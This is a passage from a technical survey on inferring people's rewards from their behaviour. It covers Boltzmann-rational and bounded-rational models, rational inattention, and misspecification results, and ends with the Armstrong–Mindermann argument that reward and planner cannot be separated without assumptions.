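To find the best policy, consider a small increase in the probability of one action. Per unit of probability, it adds Q(a) to the average value and (1/β) · (log(π(a) / d(a)) + 1) to the cost. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the increase has to come out of other actions. At the best policy, she can't gain by moving probability from any action to any other, which means that

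Q(a) − (1/β) · log(π(a) / d(a))

is the same for every action. (The extra 1 is the same for all of them, so it drops out.) Rearranging this and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

π(a) = d(a) · exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ d(a′) · exp(β · Q(a′)).

Her choice probabilities are therefore proportional to the default policy times exp(β times value). If the default is uniform, d cancels and leaves the ordinary softmax. Action-level Boltzmann noise thus describes an agent who starts with no leaning towards any action and is penalised for every departure from random choice. She never chooses an action whose default probability is zero, however valuable it is, as if it were missing from her choice set.

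Suppose the commuter's default is to take A on 80% of days and B and C on 10% each. Routes A, B and C are worth 4, 5 and 1, and β is 1. The table compares some of the policies she could follow.

| Policy | Average reward | Cost of leaving the default | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the default | 3.800 | 0 | 3.800 |
| Always A | 4.000 | 0.223 | 3.777 |
| Always B | 5.000 | 2.303 | 2.697 |
| A 74.3%, B 25.2%, C 0.5% | 4.239 | 0.165 | 4.074 |

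The last row shows the best she can do. She takes A on 74% of days, although B is worth 1 more, because the effort of overriding her habit more often would outweigh the gain.

### A default that passes for a preference

An observer who assumes a uniform default and β = 1 will see A chosen 2.94 times as often as B and infer that A is worth log 2.94 ≈ 1.08 more than B. This estimate has the wrong sign, and more days of data will make the observer more confident in it.

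The error follows from a general rule. Since

d(a) · exp(β · R(a)) = exp(β · (R(a) + (log d(a)) / β)),

an agent with default d and reward R behaves exactly like one with a uniform default and a reward bonus of (log d(a)) / β for each action. For the commuter, the bonus is −0.22 for A and −2.30 for B and C. That favours A over B by 2.08, which outweighs the 1 by which B is really better. The rule also holds for longer tasks, where the bonus applies to each action in each state. It works in the same way as the adjustments for the base measure over policies and for the density in LESS.

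This ambiguity is more harmful than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which leaves the order of policies unchanged. An observer who mistakes the commuter's default for a reward may advise the commuter to keep taking A.

If the observer may choose the default freely, her choices on this menu are consistent with any rewards. For any reward function R, a default proportional to π(a) · exp(−β · R(a)) reproduces her behaviour. For example, A could be her worst route, worth 1, while B is worth 5 and C is worth 4. She would still take A on 74% of days if the default gave A 99.4%, B 0.6% and C almost nothing.

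### Beliefs as the source of the default

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives the default instead of assuming it. The agent doesn't know what each option is worth. She can investigate in any way she likes before picking the option that seems best, but investigating reduces her payoff in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which makes this loss proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask.

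They prove that her choices then follow the formula above, with β equal to one over the price of information. An option's default probability is how often she picks it on average across all the situations she thinks possible. It depends on her beliefs and on the price of information. If her beliefs don't distinguish between the options in advance, the default is uniform and the formula becomes the ordinary softmax.

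One of their examples has a train worth ½ and buses worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow. With a single bus and an information price of 0.4, the solution is as follows.

| Days when the bus is fast | Default probability of the bus | Takes the bus when it is fast | Takes the bus when it is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 78% | 22% |
| 70% | 86% | 96% | 64% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, she takes a slow bus 64% of the time, although the train would be better. The bus is usually fast, so she doesn't look closely. If the payoffs doubled, she would look more carefully and take the slow bus only 19% of the time. In the last row, looking at all isn't worth the effort.

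An observer who saw only the slow days in the second row and assumed a uniform default would infer that a slow bus is better than the train by 0.23, when it is worse by 0.5. But an observer who sees both kinds of day can work out the default, because it must equal how often she takes the bus overall, which is 86% (70% of 96% plus 30% of 64%). Dividing her odds of taking the bus by the default odds then gives the right reward gap for both kinds of day. Rational inattention can therefore recover rewards that would be undetermined if the default could take any value. The observer has to know which days were slow and how much effort information takes her, and her beliefs have to match how often the bus really is fast. If the observer doesn't know how much effort information takes, only the ratios between the reward gaps can be recovered, as with an unknown β.

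The model also avoids the softmax's problem with duplicate options. Suppose a second bus always runs at the same speed as the first, and the commuter knows this. Matějka and McKay prove that she treats the two buses as one option, so the train keeps its share and the buses divide the rest in any proportion. This result depends on her beliefs. If she instead thinks exactly one of the two buses is fast each day, she never takes the train, because one of the buses is sure to beat it.

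Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular. Suppose the bus is fast on only 20% of days, so she always takes the train without checking. A new shared taxi is excellent when the bus is slow and terrible when the bus is fast. She now has a good reason to check the bus, and she takes it on days when it turns out to be fast. Matějka and McKay point out that no random utility model, in which each option gets a random bonus, can produce this pattern. Observing it is therefore evidence against the softmax, whatever the rewards are, as long as they don't depend on the menu.

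### Paying for each step of thought

Rational inattention models penalize the agent for acquiring information but don't describe how the agent acquires it. Other resource-rational models penalize each step of a calculation and specify which step, if any, is worth taking next.

Suppose a planner has found a route worth 5 and could check another, which is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. Only a 10 would change her mind, and it would gain her 5, so checking is worth 5 × ¼ = 1.25 on average. She should check if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that to her. If she has already found a route worth 10, checking is worth nothing and she should stop.

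Researchers can't directly observe such mental steps, so Callaway and colleagues designed a task called Mouselab-MDP that has people plan by clicking. A participant plans a route through a web of positions whose rewards are hidden, and clicks on a position to reveal its reward. In one version, the web has 16 hidden gains and losses, and each click causes a three-second wait. The clicks give researchers far more information about planning than the final choice does, because this version has only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible orders of clicking.

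In the first experiment in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (2018), the model with the best trade-off between clicks and reward predicted people's planning more accurately than earlier models did. In the second, it also captured how people changed their strategies when the structure of the environment changed. But people systematically depart from the optimal strategy, as they tend to examine positions in the order in which they would reach them, even when starting from the far end would be more efficient.

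As in the Overcooked tests, the rewards were known, so the results don't show whether an observer could use the model to learn what people want.

### A walker who forgets

Memory can also be the scarce resource. Zhu and colleagues work in computational rationality, which treats people as doing the best they can within their cognitive limits. Their agent chooses well given what it remembers, but its memory decays. They tested it in a simulated T-shaped maze, where the agent can look into a room at the bottom to see an object. It earns a reward if it then goes to the arm that holds the same object, and the reward shrinks with each step.

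At every step, each remembered sighting of the object has a probability θ of being lost. If θ is 0.4, for example, a single sighting has only a 22% chance of surviving three steps. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy for each value of θ, and the policies differ in sensible ways:

- With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm.
- At θ = 0.4, it stays to collect several sightings.
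- At θ = 0.7, it goes back to check again when it has forgotten.
- At θ = 1, it doesn't bother to look and guesses.

A Boltzmann observer would have to treat the extra looks and return trips as random errors.

The observer infers θ with particles, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method does, but each particle pairs a possible value of θ with a guess about what the agent currently remembers. Averaged over simulated agents with 11 different values of θ, the error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and was about 0.009 after 100 steps. Partway through one run, the estimate was split between 0.4 and 0.6, because agents with different memories can act alike for a while.

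The observer knew how the maze worked, what form the forgetting took, what the agent had seen and how random its choices were. It also knew the agent's reward, because it used policies that Zhu and colleagues had already trained on that reward. If the reward had been unknown, some of the behaviour would have been ambiguous. For example, an agent that forgets everything at once would skip the room, but so would an agent with perfect memory that didn't care which arm it reached.

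Zhu and colleagues also trained an artificial assistant that could either remind the agent of what it had seen or tell it where to go. The assistant learned to give more reminders to moderately forgetful agents and to direct those that would forget a reminder immediately. Knowing why an agent errs can therefore be useful even when its goal is already known.

### Fixing the reward to measure the limits

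*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) uses a method called inverse bounded rational control, in which the investigator states what the agent ought to want and then infers its limits from its behaviour. The agent faces separate penalties for departing from its default actions, such as clinical guidelines, for departing from its prior beliefs about how the world works, and for surprising changes in its beliefs about the current situation. The best policy is again the default times an exponential of value. The second penalty can be negative, which makes the agent's beliefs pessimistic instead of optimistic.

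In one illustration of the method, simulated doctors can either order another test or declare a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. One doctor overestimates how much the tests reveal. Another interprets the tests correctly but requires too little evidence before stopping. Both tend to declare a patient ill after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would wait for a third.

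Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that neither doctor is biased, so it attributes their haste to their preferences. It estimates a ratio of −2.70 for the first doctor and −2.60 for the second, both ± about 0.3. These estimates understate how much both doctors mind misdiagnosis and don't distinguish their biases. With the ratio fixed at −3.6, Jarrett and colleagues could tell the biases apart.

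Fixing the reward creates the opposite risk. An unbiased doctor who minded misdiagnosis less would also stop early, and the method would have to attribute this to a bias. The same problem affects Jarrett and colleagues' analysis of records from 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study. They found that doctors seemed less optimistic when diagnosing women, patients over 75 and carriers of a gene linked to the disease. But the analysis assigned the same reward to every diagnosis. If doctors care more about being certain with some patients than with others, that difference in values could look like a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues leave open how far such limits can be identified.

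### Can a free cost function explain anything?

If the observer may choose the cost function after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour can count as optimal. Suppose a commuter always takes A although B is worth 1 more to her. The observer can call this optimal by assuming that considering B takes effort worth more than 1 to her. If she takes B only when it rains, the observer can assume that considering B takes less effort in the rain.

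*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) gives this worry a formal basis. It shows that, for a given set of prior beliefs, a rationally inattentive agent can reproduce any model in which each option's value gets a random bonus, if the cost of information can take a more general form than entropy. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) complains that researchers sometimes move from using resource rationality as a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. If the method can always find a suitable cost, finding one is not evidence for that claim.

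One reply is to fix the cost in advance. Matějka and McKay's cost has only one free parameter, the cost per unit of information, and in Mouselab-MDP the experimenter imposes a wait on each click. But waiting may bother some people more than others. In a dissertation on the same task, Felso fits several planning costs to each person, including one for looking further into the future. This explains people's planning better than simpler models do, but it makes it easier to describe a bad plan as a good one for someone with unusual costs.

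Another reply is to hold the penalty for departing from the default constant and change the task. Suppose the stakes double, so that the commuter's routes are worth 8, 10 and 2. If she has an 80% default for A but really prefers B, her share of walks along A drops from 74% to 52%. If she has a uniform default and really prefers A, by 1.08 at the original stakes, that share rises from 74% to 90%. The two explanations therefore predict the same choices at the original stakes but different choices at the doubled stakes, provided that her default and the penalty for departing from it stay the same. Under rational inattention, however, the default itself changes with the stakes.

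People seem to adjust their effort to the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people problems that required planning for between one and eight subgoals. Participants tended to start with the minimum planning depth each problem needed. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* links the time players spend on a move to how much they stand to gain from thinking. These findings count against a fixed budget, but many cost functions would predict them.

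Even a model with an unrestricted cost function can fail a test if that function must stay the same across tasks. Suppose one of a commuter's two routes is blocked each morning, each equally often, and she can make an effort to find out which. Choosing the open route is worth 1 on ordinary days and 4 on days when she has a meeting. She chooses correctly on 60% of ordinary days and 80% of meeting days. The extra accuracy would have gained her only 0.2 on ordinary days, and she did without it, so it must cost at least 0.2. On meeting days it gained her 0.8, so it must cost at most 0.8. If the percentages were reversed, the extra accuracy would have to cost both at most 0.2 and at least 0.8, which is impossible.

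This is a revealed-preference test, which economists first developed for shopping. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the classic version, Afriat's theorem. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper. No utility function that always favours more goods can explain both purchases. If her purchases contain no such contradiction, even through a longer chain of baskets, the theorem constructs a family of utility functions that fit them. Any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits will also fit, so Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate isn't useful and works with sets instead. The same approach extends to agents who choose what to observe as well as what to do. The observer then has to find utilities and costs of attention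 that fit together.

In the example of the blocked routes, the observer could put the cost of attention between 0.2 and 0.8 only by knowing the stakes. If the stakes are unknown too, the commuter's greater accuracy on meeting days shows only that she had at least as much to gain on those days, not how much more. Even this conclusion assumes that the cost of attention is the same on both kinds of day. If she drinks more coffee before meetings, a lower cost might explain her greater accuracy.

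## How far does a wrong model of error distort the inferred reward?

Any behavioural model that replaces Boltzmann noise will also be wrong about some people, so whether to switch depends on how much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward. Two papers co-authored by Anca Dragan seem to give opposite advice. One finds that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring her behaviour. The other finds that Boltzmann noise works well for many biased people, as long as the observer fits β to data.

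### Biases built into the planner

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied simulated agents because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward function. They started from the Bellman update, which a perfect planner repeats to find the optimal Q-values. For each action, the update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The highest total becomes the new value of the current state. They built eight kinds of irrational agent by changing one part of the update at a time.

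| Part of the update | Resulting biases |
|---|---|
| Taking the highest total | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of the next states | Optimism or pessimism; misjudging how far chance affects outcomes |
| Reward | Shrinking large gains and losses, and weighing losses differently from gains |
| Adding present and future reward | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | A low discount factor; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

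Each bias has an adjustable strength. An optimist, for example, multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), where ω is the strength of the bias, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With ω = 3.16, an optimist who faces a fair coin toss between a reward of 1 and nothing acts as if she had a 96% chance of winning.

The first test used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and knew the type and strength of the agent's bias. Every bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the agent revealed more about its reward than a perfect planner did. The optimist with ω = 3.16 revealed the most.

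Chan and colleagues compared the perfect planner with each bias at its best strength. Many other strengths made inference worse, so the comparison shows how much a bias can reveal about the reward, which may be more than it usually reveals.

They found a similar pattern on a five-by-five grid with holes in the ice and two rewards. In one layout, a perfect planner always walks round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other reward is worth 1 or nothing. An agent who looks only five steps ahead goes for the other reward if it is worth 1, so her route shows which value it has.

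### A short-sighted driver

In the driving task, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping to a target speed. The four candidate reward functions differ only in how much she cares about that speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars under all four. If she plans three or five steps ahead, she merges when she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the front car when she cares a lot.

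| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward | Cosine similarity of inferred and true reward weights | Score from acting on the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

An observer who identified the reward function with certainty would gain log 4 ≈ 1.386. If two of the four reward functions lead to each manoeuvre, an observer gains log 2 ≈ 0.693 from seeing the manoeuvre. If one reward function leads to overtaking and three to merging, the gain is 0.562. The gains in the table match these last two values almost exactly, so the observer seems to have learned which manoeuvre the driver chose and little else.

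The last two columns come from a different inference method, which searches for a single best estimate. Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights, so an observer who doesn't know them would probably do worse. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is the score for driving straight ahead at constant speed. With a planning depth of seven, the inferred weights were far from the true ones, but acting on them still scored 0.856, so an observer can misjudge someone's priorities and still drive acceptably on her behalf.

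Short planning doesn't always help an observer infer the reward. When the walker stopped searching the maze after 20 squares, her behavior didn't show that she wanted the orange prize. A bias helps reveal the reward only when it makes people with different rewards behave differently.

### When ignoring the behaviour works better

In these tests the observer knew the bias. Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume Boltzmann noise at β = 10 instead. This harmed inference far more than any of the biases had when the observer knew about them, and the observer could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

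In one of their grid examples, an agent who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the reward at the bottom of the grid and walks to it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise thinks the agent has also considered the reward at the top, and concludes that the top reward can't be much better than the bottom one.

The measure of accuracy was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. If all 64 candidates are equally likely at the start, an observer who ignores the behaviour has a loss of log 64 ≈ 4.2. An observer who becomes certain of the truth half the time and gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 the other half has a higher average loss, 5.8. A loss above the prior's is therefore a sign of overconfidence, and doesn't show that the behaviour usually misled the observer.

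In many cases, even a partly wrong model of the agent's bias led to better reward inference than Boltzmann noise did. This was true of models that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, and of models that assumed a low discount factor when the agent really stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, or the reverse.

### Keeping Boltzmann noise but fitting β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested a less demanding remedy. The observer first assigns a person a reward function to pursue and finds the β that best fits her choices. The observer then uses this β to infer her own reward function.

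In the simulations, agents crossed a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and an observer inferred the reward for each of four colours from five pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared observers that used the fitted β, a default of β = 1, or exact knowledge of how the agent erred. They scored each observer by regret, where 0 matches acting on the true reward function and 1 matches acting at random.

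For agents with ordinary Boltzmann noise, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than the default if the agents were very noisy. For agents with one of three biases from Chan and colleagues' list, fitting β helped when the bias was a low discount factor or a focus on intense moments, but made no difference when it was optimism. The results for agents with both a low discount factor and a focus on intense moments were as follows:

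| Observer's model | Regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise, β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Boltzmann noise, fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| True model of the biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Fitting β removed most of the avoidable regret in this case. But the gap between 0.37 and 0.11 is a little under two standard errors if the estimates are independent, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the commuter's rewards for routes A, B and C are (4, 5, 1) and she takes A by mistake. That choice favours the wrong rewards (5, 4, 1) over the true ones by e^β to 1. The odds are 1.3 to 1 if the observer assumes β = 0.25, 2.7 to 1 for β = 1 and 148 to 1 for β = 5. An observer who assumes too low a β also learns slowly from her good choices, but can make up for that by watching longer. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of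 the true reward function, given a suboptimal choice, falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

They also claim that a low β doesn't harm the best estimate if the person never errs, because the true reward function then fits best at any β. The proof leaves out the softmax's denominator, and the claim fails in simple cases. If a commuter can take route A or route B and always takes B, rewards of 0 for A and 5 for B fit better than the true rewards of 4 and 5 at any β above zero. The observer will still rank B first but will overestimate how much better it is.

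Underestimating β can also lead the observer to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, where the default β was again 1, agents were very noisy when they demonstrated a path (β = 0.1) and very accurate when they compared two paths (β = 10). Using the right β to choose what to ask was particularly important in this simulation. In another, the default of 10 was too high for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most accurate kind, and the β used to interpret the answers mattered more.

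In their user study, Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to each give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on the screen. They then fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth, for 35 tests in total. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

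The demonstrations were hard by design. The grid advanced six times a second, and a marker kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. Many of the mistakes were probably slips of the hand, which Boltzmann noise describes better than it describes a planning bias.

### Why the two studies disagree

Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it. Ghosal and colleagues found that a high default β makes inference worse. With short-sighted agents, raising β from 1 to 5 reduced accuracy, and lowering it to 0.5 improved it. The values in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards, but overconfidence from too high a β could explain much of Chan and colleagues' result.

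The two studies also simulated people differently. Except for those with Boltzmann noise, Chan and colleagues' agents always took the action that their biased calculation ranked highest. Ghosal and colleagues' agents made a biased calculation and then chose with Boltzmann noise at β = 1, so the observer's model was partly right. The scoring differed too. Log loss is very high when the observer is confidently wrong about the exact reward function, whereas regret measures only the reward that the observer loses by acting on an average of the plausible reward functions.

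In the maze, an observer who assumed a full search with β = 1 wrongly concluded that the walker who examined only 20 squares didn't want the orange prize. Suppose the observer had first fitted β in the same maze, using prizes known to be worth 10 and 3 to the walker (all numbers here are again illustrative). She would have taken the smaller prize most of the time, and the best fit would have been β = 0. The observer would then have avoided the false conclusion, but only by ignoring her choices and keeping the prior.

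If the calibration takes place in the straight corridor, where she finds both prizes, β = 1 fits perfectly. An observer who then uses β = 1 in the maze makes the original mistake. A fitted β is therefore reliable only if the calibration task is about as hard as the task used to infer the reward.

In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the best-fitting β was similar for every reward function when agents were short-sighted, but it varied when they were optimists, so a value from one reward function didn't carry over well to another. A close fit to behaviour also didn't guarantee the right reward. When agents had a discount factor of 0.1, Boltzmann noise could match their behaviour almost perfectly, but about equally well with many different reward functions, and the observer who knew the bias still did better.

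### Which errors leave the ranking intact

Simulations cover only the biases and environments that researchers choose to test. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for general rules. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and infers a reward function that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if the behavioural model were right. They then ask whether this inferred reward function must have the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it must rank all policies in the same order.

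An observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model finds the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The commuter whose default was to take A on 80% of days breaks this condition, because she takes A more often than B, the best action. If her default is instead 40% for A and 30% each for B and C, she takes A on 33% of days, B on 66% and C on 1%. An observer who doesn't know about the default will still conclude that B is best.

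Getting the whole ranking right is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that this is guaranteed only if the person really has Boltzmann noise with the same β in every state. The observer may have the wrong value of β, since that only rescales the rewards, but any other error could change the ranking. With the 40% default, the observer infers that B beats A by 0.71 and A beats C by 3.29, when the true gaps are 1 and 3. Taking B on 80% of days and C on 20% is worth 4.2, more than always taking A, but the inferred rewards rank it below A. If route B sometimes closed at short notice and left her with only C, the observer might wrongly advise her to take A every day.

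The other common models are less robust to error. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any error in the model can lead to the wrong optimal policies. The maximum causal entropy model preserves the ranking if only its noise level is wrong, but any other error can change the ranking. There is no simple description of which errors preserve the optimal policies under this model, partly because a person who follows it may favour a worse action that keeps more options open.

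The theorem about β is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' warning against overestimating it, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and lets rewards be any size. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had five pieces of feedback, so a few mistakes could dominate the inference. The candidate reward functions also all had the same overall size, so the observer couldn't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

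### Small errors with large effects

Under all the standard models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead the observer to the wrong optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in either, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. This distance runs from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, where 180 degrees would mean exact opposites. The result contradicts Skalse and Abate's 2023 presumption that nearly correct values would give nearly correct rankings.

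An error of only 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can lead to the wrong advice. Suppose someone can take a course that costs her 90 this year and pays 102 next year, or keep her present job, which is worth 1. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the course is worth −90 + 0.90 × 102 = 1.8 to her. With β = 1, she takes it with probability 69%. An observer who knows the cost of the course and the value of the job infers the payment from this probability. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91, the inferred payment is 100.9. An adviser who then uses this figure with the correct factor of 0.90 values the course at 0.8, which is less than the value of the job, and tells her not to take it.

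If the course had no cost and a delayed benefit of 2, the same error would have lowered its inferred value only from 1.80 to 1.78. Small errors in the discount factor seriously distort the inferred value when large costs and large delayed benefits nearly cancel. The theorem covers every possible reward function, including those that produce such cases.

Errors in transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose the commuter knows that a shortcut brings a fine on 1% of days, but the observer thinks it is 2%. The observer will infer that the fine bothers her half as much as it does. The same happens if the true rate is 2% and she believes it is 1%. This may help explain why fitting β didn't help with optimists, who misjudge the odds.

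These results may not apply to an observer who can rule out some reward functions in advance. For example, if only one transition carries reward, assuming the wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal. But the observer has to be sure that the true reward function has this form.

Small errors in the choice probabilities themselves can also reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including both kinds of softmax. The problem arises when people are almost indifferent. If a commuter takes route A on 50.1% of days and route B on the rest, a model that is off by 0.2 percentage points can reverse her inferred preference. At β = 1 the rewards of the two routes differ by only 0.004, so advising her to take B would leave her only slightly worse off. Skalse and Abate's distance measure doesn't reflect how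 small this loss is, because it rescales reward functions to a standard size before comparing them.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) instead uses the Euclidean distance between reward functions. Many of its results assume strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction at a rate of at least some fixed m > 0. An error in the human model that changes the slope of the log-likelihood by at most δ then moves the best estimate of the reward by at most δ/m.

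Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds, and that they assume a single best-fitting reward function, which is rare in practice. Potential shaping, for instance, changes the reward function without changing the likelihood, so the curvature in that direction is zero. They also object to the use of Euclidean distance. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the reward function far from the original but keeps the same ranking, while a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative but has the opposite ranking.

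For a choice between two routes at β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the share of days the person takes route B. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Raising p from 50% to 50.9% therefore increases the inferred advantage of B by only 0.04, whereas raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases it by 2.3. So a small model error is most likely to reverse the inferred preference when the person is nearly indifferent, and most likely to distort the size of that preference when the person almost never errs.

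### When carelessness varies from place to place

The theorem about rankings requires β to be the same in every state, which seems unlikely for real people. Suppose the commuter takes route B nine times as often as A on the way to work, but only three times as often on the way home. Since log 9 is twice log 3, her preference for B may be twice as strong in the morning, or her noise level, 1/β, may be half as high. An observer who assumes a constant β will still identify the best route in each direction, because the commuter takes it most often. But if the city can keep B open only in the morning or only in the evening, the observer will choose the morning, which might help the commuter no more than the evening would.

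Lerner tries to learn how β varies from state to state. In this model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(Σ β(s) · R(s)), where the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. Both β(s) and R(s) are weighted sums of the same features of the state, such as how steep or crowded it is.

This form doesn't quite capture carelessness. Carelessness at a junction would make her choice between the exits more random, whereas a low β there makes the reward for being at the junction count for less on every route that passes through it. A softmax over Q-values with a separate β for each state would make the choice itself more random.

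The evidence for the model is also limited. In a small simulated grid, Lerner recovered the weights for both reward and β from agents that followed the model exactly, but did not compile systematic results or test the model on human data.

For one person, the model is the same as ordinary trajectory noise with a reward of β(s) · R(s). Given enough varied states, an observer might be able to split this product into its two factors, each a weighted sum, because the factorisation is unique up to scale. But both factors have the same form, so the observer can't tell which is the reward. Lerner therefore proposes studying several people who have the same reward function but are careless in different places. The factor they all share must then be the reward.

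That solution fails if everyone finds the same places confusing, because they would then share both factors. It also depends on β being a weighted sum of features. If β can take any value in each state, doubling everybody's β in the evening and halving the evening rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, however many people the observer studies.

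## Is there a proof that reward and rationality cannot be separated?

Lerner's observer couldn't separate β from reward because both were unknown and behaviour depended only on their product. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They prove that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can learn nothing about the reward function from any amount of behaviour. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, but they prove only part of that claim.

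### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann write a policy π as p(R), the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R. An explanation of someone's behaviour is a pair (p, R), and it is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the person's complete policy and the environment fully. The observer can therefore already predict every action, and would learn nothing by watching the person for longer.

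For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Also, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward function and few on the planner. But if the observer knows that the planner is a softmax with a given β, the only ambiguities left in the reward function are potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

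Suppose the commuter takes route A every morning. The table shows four explanations compatible with this behavior, with rewards between −1 and 1 as in the paper. The last row is an illustration using her usual rewards of 4, 5 and 1, divided by 5.

| Planner | Rewards of A, B and C | Effect of switching her to B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0, 0 | Loses 1 a day |
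| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0, 0 | Gains 1 a day |
| Indifferent: takes A whatever the rewards are | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Easily satisfied: tries the routes in order and keeps the first worth at least 0.5 | 0.8, 1, 0.2 | Gains 0.2 a day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent explanations degenerate. Anyone can build them from a person's policy without knowing anything else about her. The greedy pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of that reward and uses a planner that minimises it.

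### What a helper could lose

A policy's regret is the gap between its expected return and the best possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy π a helper follows on the commuter's behalf,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

For some reward function, the helper's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

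The half comes from comparing the helper's regret under a reward function R and its negative, −R. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose policy π′ has this regret under R. If R is the true reward function, the helper's regret is the best possible return minus its own return. If −R is the true reward function, the helper could have followed π′ instead, so its regret is at least its own return minus that of π′, with both returns measured by R. The two regrets add up to at least M, so one of them is at least M/2.

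With two routes and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2 a day. A helper who always sends the commuter along A could incur that much, since A might be worth −1 and B worth 1. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less. But this bound doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. A helper with some reason to think the commuter doesn't hate the route she takes every day can expect to do much better.

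### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Theorems of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, often stop applying once the observer prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in that program's length.

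Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits. A program could generate that pair, apply its planner to its reward function to get the policy, and then build the indifferent pair, which combines a planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward is with a reward of zero everywhere. If the extra steps take 200 bits, the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Short pieces of code can also turn the policy into the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

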